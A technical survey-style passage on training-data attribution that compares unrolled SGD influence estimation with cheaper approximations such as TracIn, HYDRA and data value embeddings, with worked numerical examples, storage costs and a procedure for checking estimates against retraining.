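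Every operation on $u$ is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query vectors returns the same weighted sum of their scores. Scoring training examples against the average validation gradient therefore takes one backward pass, as it does for a single test example. The average doesn't show which validation images a training example helped and which it harmed. Computing this exactly for 10,000 images would take 10,000 backward passes.

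Chen and colleagues tried to recover many rows from fewer passes. Their method chooses mixes of queries, runs a backward pass for each mix, and uses a matching forward pass to find how much each query's row overlaps with the result. They tested it by retraining an image classifier without random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. For 500 test images, 100 backward passes and 100 forward passes gave a correlation of 0.45, while a separate backward pass for every image gave 0.91. On a small language model, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.995. The method used less than half as many passes but lost about half the correlation, so it is a poor substitute when each individual score matters.

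### Storing the states

The same NeurIPS reviewer also asked whether the method must store every gradient, and whether an example could then be removed by subtracting its gradients from the sum. The method stores parameters and recomputes gradients from them. Subtraction would also give a different answer, because it ignores how later updates depend on earlier ones. In the three-step run, it would put the effect of example 1 at −0.1 instead of −0.081.

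For small models the storage is modest. Hara's MNIST training took about 15,600 steps, so a network with 100,000 parameters, each a 32-bit number, would need around 6 GB. A model with one billion parameters would need 4 GB per state, or 40 TB for 10,000 steps.

The alternative is to save some of the states and recompute the rest. Suppose training saves every 100th state. To work backward through the final 100 steps, the program loads the last checkpoint, reruns training from there and keeps that segment's 100 states in working storage. After using them in reverse order, it deletes them and moves to the preceding checkpoint. The checkpoints and the working storage take 400 GB each, or about 800 GB in total. The reruns repeat 99 steps per segment, or 9,900 in all, which is roughly one more training run. Spacing the checkpoints 50 or 200 steps apart would require storing 250 states instead of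 200.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, reduce storage further by applying the idea recursively. Their algorithm, REPLAY, splits the run into $k$ segments and saves the start of each. It then splits the last segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on until it reaches consecutive steps. This takes storage proportional to $k\log_kT$ and up to $T\log_kT$ extra training steps. For the one-billion-parameter model and 10,000 steps, the options compare as follows:

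| Method | States held | Storage | Extra training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 10,000 | 40 TB | 0 |
| Save every other state | 5,000 | 20 TB | 5,000 |
| Save every 100th state and rerun the gaps | 200 | 800 GB | 9,900 |
| REPLAY with $k=10$ | about 40 | 160 GB | up to 40,000 |

The extra steps are in addition to the backward pass. *GUILD* (2026), which uses attribution to guide the collection of demonstrations for imitation learning, rebuilds missing states with REPLAY. Computing exact derivatives through a whole training run, as MAGIC does, also requires saved or recomputed states, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training. Retracing only the last epoch or compressing the gradients would reduce the compute but lose some information.

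Engstrom and colleagues reject saving only the final state and running SGD in reverse, because even plain SGD is not reversible in general and reversing it causes numerical precision problems. The one-parameter example shows both problems. With a learning rate of 1, each step moves the parameter exactly to the current example, which erases its previous value. With a learning rate of 0.1, each reverse step divides by 0.9, so a rounding error grows almost 38,000-fold over 100 steps.

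### What to log

Recomputing a state gives the original values only if the rerun repeats everything that affected the update. The parameters alone are not enough.

| Item | Why the rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Batch indices, in order | They determine which gradients each update averages |
| Learning rate at each step | Warmup and decay schedules change it during training |
| Random seeds for data augmentation | The model trained on altered copies of the examples |
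| Random seeds for dropout | Dropout turns off a different random set of units at each step |
| Batch-norm state | The layer keeps running averages for use at test time |
| Optimizer state | Momentum and Adam carry averages of past gradients into the next update |

The log should also include any other setting that changes an update, such as the gradient-clipping threshold or numerical precision. Everything in the log except the batch-norm and optimizer states takes little space. For batches of 64, the indices for 10,000 steps take about 2.6 MB. Deng and colleagues consider batch composition and the learning-rate schedule straightforward to match from a training log.

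The augmentation and dropout seeds are necessary even when training saves every state, because working backward through the run recomputes gradients. Hara's MNIST classifier trained on images shifted at random by up to 2 pixels in each direction, which allows 25 versions of every image if the shifts are whole pixels. The score for each step should use the gradient of the version trained on at that step. Deriving each seed from the step number and the example's index is the easiest way to support reruns from a checkpoint. Otherwise the checkpoint must include the random-number generator's state, since with only the original seed, the generator would have to be replayed from the beginning.

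Storing the optimizer state takes one extra vector as large as the model for momentum and two for Adam. A checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter model trained with Adam therefore takes 12 GB instead of 4 GB. If the working storage also has to hold those vectors, the 800 GB in the example above becomes 2.4 TB.

Batch norm also violates the SGD-influence formula's assumption that each example's loss is independent of the rest of the batch. During training, it rescales each unit's values using the batch's mean and variance. Deleting an image changes these statistics and therefore the losses of the remaining images. Giving the image zero weight in the loss but leaving it in the batch preserves the statistics, but the image still affects the model through them. Anyone checking the estimates by retraining has to choose between these two counterfactuals.

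### How a mismatch shows itself

A rerun with the wrong settings usually finishes and produces plausible scores. Suppose the rerun of the three-step example takes the examples in the order 2, 1, 4. It ends at 0.652 instead of 0.661, and the backward pass gives examples 1, 2 and 4 scores of −0.072, −0.162 and −0.372. These scores are correct for the new order and rank the examples as before, but for the original run the first is 11% too small and the second is 5% too small.

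The simplest test is to continue each rerun to the next checkpoint and compare the result with the saved state, which takes one extra step per segment. Logging the training loss at every step helps to locate the cause:

- With a wrong batch or a wrong random seed, the loss is usually off at the first step of the rerun.
- With a missing optimizer state, the first loss matches, because the parameters and the batch are the same, and the trouble starts at the second. With momentum of 0.9 and a steady gradient, the first update after a reset is only a tenth of its proper size.
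- With wrong batch-norm averages, the training losses can all match while the test loss does not.

### Rounding and GPU nondeterminism

Even a rerun with all the right settings may not reproduce the states exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and some of their operations don't fix the order. Most libraries have deterministic settings that fix it, but these often slow the run. A different GPU model, number of devices or software version can still change the result.

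These small differences pass through later updates just as the effect of removing an example does, so they can grow as training goes on. Checkpoints limit the growth. With one every 100 steps, rounding differences can build up for at most 99 steps before the next segment starts from a saved state, whereas in a rerun from the beginning they could build up over all 10,000 steps. Deng and colleagues found that the error from rounding and GPU nondeterminism was small relative to the total error.

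Rounding can matter more for the retraining that serves as the check. Suppose a parameter is near 0.05, the learning rate is 0.0001, the batch has 4,096 examples and one example's gradient is 0.01. Removing the example changes the update by about $2.4\times10^{-10}$. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.05 are about $3.7\times10^{-9}$ apart, so the removal usually makes no difference to the stored parameter at that step and occasionally shifts it by a whole gap. The backward pass computes the effect directly, without subtracting two nearly equal models. If the estimate and the retrained model disagree about a very small effect, the retrained model may be the less reliable of the two. Retraining twice with nothing removed shows how large the noise is.

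The backward pass can also fail numerically on long runs, however accurately the rerun reproduces the states. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. The vector carried backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point value after about 20,000 steps, and this run had 30,518. The scores for 44.7% of the blocks of training text were infinite or undefined, presumably those from the earlier part of training, which the backward pass reaches last.

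Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the backward vector in an otherwise bit-for-bit identical rerun. Every score was finite, but the rank correlation with retraining was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, close to chance. Storing the vector's scale as a separate number would also prevent the overflow, because the recursion is linear. But the linear approximation would still fail to describe the run, and the early examples would get scores dozens of orders of magnitude larger than any real effect.

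Replaying only a short window from a saved checkpoint gave much better results. The test on a model with 152 million parameters used four windows of 100 steps each, and compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual changes after retraining without random subsets of the data in each window. The median correlation was at least 0.86 in every window and at least 0.99 in three of them. Storing 100 sets of parameters for this model takes about 61 GB. The scores measure only how the examples in a window affect the model at the end of that window, not how much of that effect would remain after the rest of training.

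## Cheaper versions and what each leaves out

The full backward pass is practical for a small classifier but takes too much storage and computation for a large language model. Researchers have therefore replayed only part of training, used the final model in place of the earlier states, dropped the Hessian, or compressed the gradients. Most of these shortcuts also change how an example's score depends on when the example appeared in training.

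### Replaying only the last epoch

Hara and colleagues also tested a version that runs the backward pass through only the final epoch. Their MNIST training took about 780 steps per epoch for 20 epochs, so the 6 GB estimated earlier for a network with 100,000 parameters falls to about 0.3 GB. The number of Hessian-vector products also falls by a factor of 20. This version saves nothing if training lasts only one epoch.

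The score covers only the example's last appearance. In the earlier run that used examples 1 and 2 twice, example 1 gets −0.0639 instead of −0.1368. The −0.0639 is the exact effect of removing example 1 from the second epoch only.

Replaying only the last epoch captures nearly the whole effect of an example along steep directions. At a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 0.1, 780 further steps leave only 2% of an earlier effect. Along a completely flat direction, where earlier effects don't shrink, the replay would estimate only a twentieth of the true effect of an example that had the same gradient in all 20 epochs.

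Replaying only the last epoch can preserve the ranking of examples if each loses about the same share of its estimated influence. The shortcut is most likely to underrate examples the model fitted early, because their gradients are small by the last epoch even if their early appearances had a lasting effect. Mislabelled images often still have large gradients at the end, which may be why Hara and colleagues found the shortcut effective for data cleaning.

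### Replaying a chosen window

Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, extend the idea to any window of training, from step $t_1$ to step $t_2$. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the counterfactual and recorded parameters at step $t$, and $q_t$ the query vector at that step. Their score is

$$\langle q_{t_2},\delta_{t_2}\rangle-\langle q_{t_1},\delta_{t_1}\rangle$$

If $q_t$ is the gradient of the test loss, the score approximates how much the change in that loss during the window would have differed without the example. If the window is the whole run, $\delta_{t_1}$ is zero and the score equals Hara's estimate.

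The counterfactual run leaves out the example from the first step onward, not just during the window, so an example can get a score for a window in which it never appears. In the three-step run, removing example 1 creates a gap of −0.1 that later shrinks to −0.081. If the quantity of interest is the final parameter, example 1's score for steps 2 and 3 is +0.019, because those steps undid part of its effect.

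Computing the exact score under this definition takes a lot of computation. Xu and Wu's main algorithm carries one vector backward from $t_2$ and another from $t_1$, and both must go back to the first step. Their checkpoint-based algorithm takes less computation because it stops at $t_1$, but it omits how the window's steps change the gap that already existed at $t_1$. It therefore estimates the effect of deleting the example only from the window's steps. In the two-epoch run, with the second epoch as the window, the definition gives −0.0468 for example 1 and the shorter algorithm gives −0.0639.

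The paper presents the checkpoint version as a way to save storage and does not mention this difference. Its pseudocode also saves the parameters after step $t$ under the index $t$ but later loads them as the parameters before step $t$, so anyone who copies it needs to shift the index by one.

To see how influence changes over training, Xu and Wu divided each run into early, middle and late stages and scored the examples in each. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between each stage's ranking and the full run's ranking over 16 seeds. The neural network had two hidden layers of eight units, and every task had two classes.

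| Model | Data | Early stage | Middle stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | Newsgroups | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Logistic regression | EMNIST (letters) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | Adult | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | Newsgroups | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
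| Neural network | MNIST | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | EMNIST (letters) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

The late stage agreed least with the full run in all eight cases, and the middle stage agreed most in seven. The middle is therefore the better choice for someone who wants the full-run ranking but can replay only one window. These figures compare estimates with one another, not with retraining. They may also understate how well last-epoch replay does, because the window score includes the decay of effects from before the window. In one-epoch language-model training, a late window can miss important early effects. Wang and colleagues found that data from roughly the first 2,000 steps kept an unusually high influence on the final model.

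Late windows did better at finding mislabelled data. Xu and Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a small MNIST training set, 25 in all, and counted how many of the mislabelled examples were among the 25 with the most harmful scores. For the neural network, the last epoch found 21.3 on average, the full run 20.8 and leave-one-out retraining 19.9. For a convolutional network, the last epoch found 23.6 and the full run 21.8. For logistic regression with 20% of the labels flipped, the full run did better, finding 48.7 of 51, while the last epoch found 42.9.

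The gains for the networks are small, and their reliability is hard to judge. In 11 of the 12 settings, the paper reports the same standard deviation for the last epoch as for retraining, which looks like a copying error.

Xu and Wu also relabelled between 100 and 300 pictures of bramblings (a kind of finch) as daisies, then fine-tuned an image model with 86 million parameters for one epoch. In a pool of 1,000 images, those scored as most harmful included at least 98% of the mislabelled ones. Because birds and flowers are easy to tell apart and the window covered the entire fine-tuning run, this is better evidence that the backward pass works on a model of this size than that a short window is enough.

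### Keeping only the final parameters

Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021), in *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, store a single state, the final parameters $\theta_T$. Their backward pass still goes through the last epoch, but it computes every gradient and Hessian-vector product at $\theta_T$. It also needs the batch indices and learning rates.

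One state of the six-layer network takes 1.236 MB. With 50,000 MNIST images and batches of 32, an epoch has 1,563 steps, so saving the last epoch takes 1.932 GB and saving all 20 epochs takes 38.64 GB. The shortcut reduces last-epoch storage by a factor of 1,563, to a single state, but it doesn't reduce the computation, since each step still requires a Hessian-vector product.

The justification is that the parameters change little during the last epoch. This is plausible if the learning rate has decayed close to zero, but Suzuki and colleagues report only a learning rate of 0.05. If the parameters move, scores are least accurate for examples used early in the replayed stretch, because the parameters at those steps were furthest from the final ones. In the three-step run, the final-parameter version gives the last example 90% of its correct score, the middle one 70% and the first one 34%.

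Suzuki and colleagues tested the method by deleting the examples with the most harmful scores and retraining, repeating the experiment 10 times. Test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose about as much as with last-epoch replay, and on MNIST it peaked after 5,000 deletions, a tenth of the training set. They did not compare the scores with the effects of removing individual examples, so the method may be able to pick out a large group of harmful examples without scoring each one accurately.

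A checkpoint from the start of the last epoch also takes 1.236 MB on disk. Rerunning the epoch from it recovers the actual states, but takes 1,562 extra training steps and up to 1.9 GB of working storage. The final-parameter version therefore makes most sense when only the finished model is available or the epoch can't be rerun.

### Dropping the curvature

The Hessian-vector product is the most awkward part of the computation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, remove it by setting the Hessian of the training loss to zero. They keep the effect of weight decay, a penalty that pulls every parameter toward zero at each step. For SGD with weight-decay coefficient $\rho$, the gap left by removing $z_j$ then follows

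$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(1-\eta_t\rho)\,\delta_t+\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)$$

The last term applies only when $z_j$ is in the batch. Without weight decay, the estimated gap is the sum of the example's scaled gradients. The method also handles momentum, using a second vector for each example.

HYDRA works forward during training, so it needs no saved states. For every example it traces, it keeps a vector with one entry per model parameter, which can be compared with any test gradient afterward. Tracing 20,000 images for one epoch on a network with 176,122 parameters took about 49 hours with Hessian-vector products and about 3 minutes without them, a speedup of 971 times. The vectors alone would take about 14 GB in 32-bit numbers, or twice that with momentum, so the method doesn't scale to a large dataset on a large model. The published pseudocode has its two branches reversed,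 so as printed it adds the example's gradient when the example is absent from the batch.

Chen, Li and colleagues measured how much dropping the Hessian changes the scores. They trained a network with 61,706 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, for 200 epochs and traced 500 images with and without the Hessian. After epoch 100, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.986, and the scores differed in sign for 1.4% of the images. Influence functions had a correlation of 0.820 with the Hessian-based scores and a different sign for 13.0% of the images. The test measures the error relative to the Hessian-based estimate, not the accuracy of the scores against retraining.

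Their theory gives less support. For a constant learning rate, they bound the error by $LM/\rho$, where $L$ is the largest curvature, $M$ bounds the size of the influence vector, and $\rho$ is the weight decay. The bound is useful only if $L$ is smaller than $\rho$, which is usually tiny (e.g. 0.0005).

HYDRA also claims that the error from ignoring curvature disappears over time if the learning rate decays exponentially, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the curvature is 1, the weight decay is 0.01, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 10% per step. The later steps leave 39% of a gap created at the first step, while HYDRA's approximation leaves 99%. More training doesn't close the difference, because the learning rate soon becomes too small to change either number.

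### TracIn

TracIn came out a year earlier, in Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It starts from the change in the test loss at each step. By a first-order Taylor approximation, an SGD update that uses $z_j$ lowers the test loss by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. Adding this up over every step that uses $z_j$ gives

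$$\sum_{t:\,j\in S_t}\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\bigl\langle\nabla\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta_t),\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)\bigr\rangle$$

TracIn's formula resembles the backward pass with every propagation factor set to the identity, so it ignores how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. It also uses the test gradient at each step's own parameters, whereas the backward pass with identity factors would use the test gradient at the final parameters for every step. A positive TracIn score means the example helped, as does a positive change in loss after removal.

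If each batch has one example, the exact changes in test loss at each step add up to the total change over training, so it is natural to credit each change to the example used at that step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, describes one-example batches and SGD without momentum as unrealistic. With larger batches, the formula above divides each step's credit according to the examples' gradients.

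Pruthi and colleagues avoid saving every state by using a few ordinary checkpoints and, optionally, only some of the network's layers. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, computes the inner product for every training example at each checkpoint. This ignores which batch the example was in, so in a one-epoch run an example can get credit at checkpoints saved before training used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that relying on a few checkpoints can also reduce accuracy.

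The table shows how each shortcut changes the scores in the three-step run, again for a test example with value 2. It gives the estimated and true rise in test loss from removing each training example. The TracIn column uses all three steps.

| Example | Retraining | Full backward pass | Final parameters only | No curvature | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.037 | 0.134 | 0.200 |
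| 2 (second) | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.361 |
| 4 (last) | 0.566 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.497 | 0.634 |

Without curvature, the last example's score matches the full backward pass, but the second example's score is 11% higher and the first's is 23% higher. This method favors early examples because it ignores the later steps that cancel part of their effect. TracIn's scores are higher than the full backward pass by 84% for the first example and 28% for the last. Its bias toward early examples is stronger because the test gradient was also larger early in training.

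Over more steps, the bias from ignoring curvature can reverse a ranking. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 1. One example has a gradient of 2 and is followed by 20 more steps, and another has a gradient of 1 and is followed by 5. Ignoring curvature, their effects on the final parameter are 0.2 and 0.1. Including it, they are 0.024 and 0.059, so the second example has more than twice the effect of the first.

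Dropping the curvature is safe when the learning rate times the curvature, summed over the remaining steps, is well below 1. It can also preserve the ranking of examples when every example appears in every epoch, because each then appears both early and late in training. This probably helps explain HYDRA's high correlation over 200 epochs. In a one-epoch run, the number of steps after an example appears varies from none to the whole run, so the bias can distort the ranking much more.

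### Data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues keep an approximation of the curvature and still avoid replaying the run for each query. They rearrange the estimate so that everything except the test gradient goes into one vector per training example. For an example $z_j$ used at step $s$, with gradient $g_j=\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)$, the data value embedding is

$$e_j=\eta_s\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,g_j$$

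The rest of this section follows their notation, in which $H_t$ is the sum of the Hessians over the batch and the learning rate is already divided by the batch size. The vector $e_j$ is Hara's one-epoch estimate of the parameter change, so its inner product with $\nabla\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta_T)$ estimates the change in test loss.

The embedding doesn't depend on the test example, so a developer can store the embeddings once and use them to answer later questions, such as which documents contributed to a disputed output. When an example is used in several epochs, the researchers add up its embeddings.

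Computing the vectors directly would take a forward pass for each training example, and each vector would have as many entries as the model has parameters. The rest of the method avoids these two problems.

### Replacing the Hessian with gradients

The first approximation replaces the step Hessian with a sum of outer products of the batch's gradients:

$$H_t\approx\sum_{i\in S_t}g_i\,g_i^\top$$

An outer product $gg^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $g_a g_b$. Wang and colleagues call this sum the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation, but it differs from the usual Gauss-Newton matrix, which for one example is $J^\top CJ$. Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, and $C$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and language modelling,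 $C$ depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the correct label, whereas the outer product depends on both. Statisticians call the sum of these outer products the empirical Fisher matrix.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its raw score for "yes", and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss and its Gauss-Newton approximation are both 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever answer is correct. If the answer is "yes", the gradient is −0.1 and its square is 0.01, one ninth of the curvature. If the answer is "no", the gradient is 0.9 and its square is 0.81, nine times the curvature. The squared gradient equals the curvature on average when "yes" is correct 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

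Replacing the curvature with gradient outer products is more reliable when the model's probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. The model is right more often than its probabilities imply on text it has memorized, so the outer products understate the curvature and the embeddings overstate how long an example's effect lasts.

The researchers justify the replacement by writing the loss as minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The loss's second derivative has two terms, and the researchers drop the one containing the second derivative of that probability, which assumes the probability is nearly linear in the parameters. In the example above, when the answer is "yes", the dropped term accounts for 0.08 of the 0.09.

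Wang and colleagues restrict the method to cross-entropy because the gradient's outer product can be a poor estimate of the curvature under other losses, such as squared loss. At the last step of the three-step run, which uses squared loss, the gradient is −3.71 and the curvature is 1. The outer product would give a curvature of 13.8, and so a propagation factor of −0.38 instead of 0.9.

### The recursion and the running matrix

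With outer products in place of the Hessian, one propagation factor acts on a vector $v$ as follows:

$$\Bigl(I-\eta_t\sum_{i\in S_t}g_ig_i^\top\Bigr)v=v-\sum_{i\in S_t}\langle g_i,v\rangle\,\eta_tg_i$$

The later factors turn each $\eta_tg_i$ on the right into $e_i$, the embedding of example $i$. Applying this to every step after $s$ gives the recursion

$$e_j=\eta_sg_j-\eta_s\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\sum_{i\in S_t}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle\,e_i$$

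An example's embedding is its scaled gradient minus a correction for every later example, and the correction is larger when the two gradients are more alike. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing. It keeps less of its influence if many similar documents come later than if it is one of the few in the run, because the model would have learned much the same material from the later ones.

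The recursion still has a term for every pair of examples. To avoid computing them one by one, the algorithm keeps a running matrix $M=\sum_ie_ig_i^\top$ over all the later examples. It starts with $M=0$ and goes backward through the run. At each step, it

1. computes $e_j=\eta_t(g_j-Mg_j)$ for each example in the batch;
2. adds $\sum_{j\in S_t}e_jg_j^\top$ to $M$.

The matrix $I-M$ is the product of the propagation factors of all the steps visited so far, so a single matrix can summarize the effect of all later training on any gradient.

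Suppose a model with one parameter takes three training steps with a batch size of one and a learning rate of 0.1, and the gradients are −1, −0.5 and 0.4.

| Step | Gradient | $M$ on arrival | Embedding | $M$ afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.016 | −0.0492 | 0.0406 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.0406 | −0.09594 | 0.13654 |

Multiplying the factors directly gives the same result for the first example: −0.1 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.25) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.16) = −0.09594.

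The backward sweep needs the gradient of every example at the step that used it, so the developer has to save those gradients during training. It doesn't need model states or Hessian-vector products.

### Compressing the gradients

Saving full gradients would take a vector the size of the model for each example. The first reduction uses the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix to produce an output $s$. The gradient of one example's loss $\ell$ with respect to the weights is the outer product of $a$ and $\partial\ell/\partial s$. Ordinary training already computes both vectors for every example in the batch, so the program only has to store them. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, it stores 2,048 numbers per example instead of 1,048,576.

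Storing the pairs saves less space for text because the layer processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately, and the gradient is a sum over tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the pairs would contain about 2.1 million numbers, twice as many as the gradient itself.

Random projection shortens the vectors further. The program multiplies $a$ and $\partial\ell/\partial s$ by fixed random matrices that reduce each to, say, 32 numbers. The outer product of the shortened vectors has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, and summing it over tokens gives a projected gradient of that length for the layer. Such projections approximately preserve the inner products that the recursion uses. The program must project the test gradient with the same matrices.

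Wang and colleagues don't prove how accurate the projected embeddings are. An embedding is a gradient minus a combination of other vectors, so it can be close to zero, and even a small projection error would then be large relative to the embedding.

The algorithm also keeps a separate matrix $M$ for each layer and ignores curvature between parameters in different layers. For a model with 100 layers and 1,024 numbers per layer, the separate matrices take about 0.4 GB, while a single matrix for all the layers would take about 42 GB. This also reduces the arithmetic by a factor of roughly the number of layers. The researchers argue that interactions within a layer usually matter more than those between layers, a common assumption in work on influence functions. The approximation is weakest when a later update to one layer changes how much an earlier change to another layer matters.

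### Running the segments in parallel

The backward sweep has to visit the steps in order, which can be slow for a long run. Influence checkpointing divides the run into $K$ segments and sweeps through all of them at the same time, starting each with $M=0$. This gives every example an embedding for the model at the end of its own segment. The program also keeps $P_\ell$, the product of the propagation factors of each segment $\ell$. For an example in segment $\ell$, the final embedding is

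$$e_j=P_K\cdots P_{\ell+1}\,e_j^{(\ell)}$$

The matrix for the next segment acts first. The paper's version of this formula puts the embedding on the other side of the matrices, which would apply them in the wrong order. $P_\ell$ doesn't need to be calculated separately, since it equals $I-M$ at the end of the segment's sweep.

The main text of the paper describes a $K$-fold reduction in computation, but according to its appendix, total computation stays the same and parallelism shortens the running time. The intermediate products also give embeddings for the model at each of the $K$ checkpoints, so a researcher can follow how a document's influence fades as training continues.

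If nobody saved the gradients during training, the researchers suggest a cruder version that uses ordinary checkpoints. It computes each example's gradient at the first checkpoint after the step that used that example, and treats the steps between one checkpoint and the next as a single update.

### Costs on a language model

Wang and colleagues measured the computing resources the method used for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. They compared the method with LoGRA, which they considered the most efficient implementation of influence functions. Both methods used 1,024 numbers per linear layer and ran on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

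| | LoGRA | Data value embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Peak GPU memory while computing gradients | 63.6 GB | 64.6 GB, during training |
| Peak GPU memory while computing embeddings | – | 0.84 GB |
| Examples per second when preparing the stored vectors | 41.6 | 667.52 |
| Examples per second when computing influence scores | 640 | 640 |

The two preparation speeds differ 16-fold, but they cover different amounts of work. LoGRA's includes computing a new gradient for every training example at the final model, which takes about as much work as another epoch of training. The speed for data value embeddings assumes that the gradients were already saved during training. The researchers argue that saving them adds little time, because the program can write to disk while training continues. But a developer who hadn't saved them would have to repeat the training run,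 and most of the advantage would disappear.

Disk space is the larger obstacle to using the method at scale. At the same rate, the whole Pile would take about 17 TB. The total also grows with the number of epochs, because the method stores a new embedding each time training uses an example, while LoGRA stores one vector per example. The researchers chose 1,024 numbers per layer because of disk space, not computation.

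The embeddings also assume plain SGD, although Pythia was trained with AdamW. The scores agreed well with the results of retraining on small networks trained with SGD, but those tests used full gradients without random projection.

### The versions side by side

SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, averages gradients and curvature over segments of the training run. The table compares the other versions with the full backward pass.

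| Version | What to store | What it leaves out | When it is safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backward pass (Hara and colleagues) | Every state, or checkpoints to rebuild them | The example's own curvature when it appears more than once | Each example has a small share of every update |
| Last-epoch replay (Hara and colleagues) | States from the last epoch | The example's earlier appearances | Many epochs, and a search for examples the model still gets wrong |
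| Window replay that stops at the window's start (Xu and Wu) | States from the window, or a checkpoint before it | Effects from before the window | The question concerns only that part of training |
| Final parameters (Suzuki and colleagues) | One state | Changes in the parameters during the replayed epoch | The learning rate has decayed close to zero |
| HYDRA (Chen, Li and colleagues) | One vector per traced example, or two with momentum | Curvature of the training loss | Little curvature in later steps, or every example appears in every epoch |
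| TracIn with checkpoints (Pruthi and colleagues) | A few checkpoints | Curvature, batch order and changes between checkpoints | A rough ranking is enough |
| Data value embeddings (Wang and colleagues) | A compressed gradient and an embedding for each use of an example | Part of the Hessian, curvature between layers and detail lost in projection | Cross-entropy loss, one epoch and many later queries |

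## Checking the estimates against actual retraining

A researcher can check the accuracy of any of these versions by removing examples one at a time, retraining the model each time, and comparing the measured changes with the estimates. This takes one training run per example, so the published tests use small models, a small sample of the training set or both.

### The procedure

A test of single removals has five steps:

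1. Choose the examples to remove before looking at any scores.
2. Train the model once with every random seed fixed, record the run and compute the estimates.
3. For each chosen example, train again from the same starting parameters, with the same batches in the same order, and leave out only that example's gradient.
4. Train again with nothing removed, to see how much the result changes for other reasons.
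5. Subtract the recorded run's test loss from each retrained model's test loss, and compare the differences with the estimates.

A retraining test on only the highest-scoring examples can't find influential ones that the method missed. *LoRIF* drew its 50 test examples at random before computing any scores. But a random 50 out of 1,024 contains, on average, only about one of the 20 most influential examples. Anyone who plans to act on the highest-scoring examples should test those as well as a random sample.

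Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Deleting an example from the data file moves every later example up by one place, so each later batch loses one member and gains another. If the program shuffles the data, removing one example usually changes the entire order. Either way, the measured change includes the effect of the new batches. It is safer to keep the example in its batch, set its loss to zero and divide by the original batch size.

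Holding the randomness fixed matters because the effect of one example is usually much smaller than the difference between two runs with different seeds. Suppose the test loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example changes it by 0.0001. With fresh seeds for every run, it would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to measure the effect with a standard error half its size. *LoRIF* uses the same starting parameters, data order and batches for both runs in a pair. It also turns off dropout and TF32, a faster but less precise number format for matrix multiplication, and uses deterministic GPU operations.

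If these settings work, the run with nothing removed reproduces the recorded run exactly and the measured noise is zero. Rounding error can still be much larger than a small effect, as in the earlier example of a parameter near 0.05. A better check in that case is to shift one parameter by the smallest possible amount at the start of training and measure how much the final loss changes. If this noise is as large as the spread of the true effects, even a perfect estimate would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the measured effects.

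Retraining can start from the state saved just before the first step from which the example is removed, because the original run and the retraining run are identical until then. This cuts the computation by at least 90% if the example is removed only from the last of 10 epochs, but saves very little if it is removed from every epoch.

### What the metrics measure

Suppose removing each of six examples changes the test loss by −50, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 40 thousandths. The table compares three sets of estimates with these true values. The Jaccard index compares only the most negative and the most positive example in each list, while the Pearson correlation uses all six values.

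| Estimates | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Jaccard index | Pearson | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50, 2, 1, −1, −2, 40 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.995 | 2.6 |
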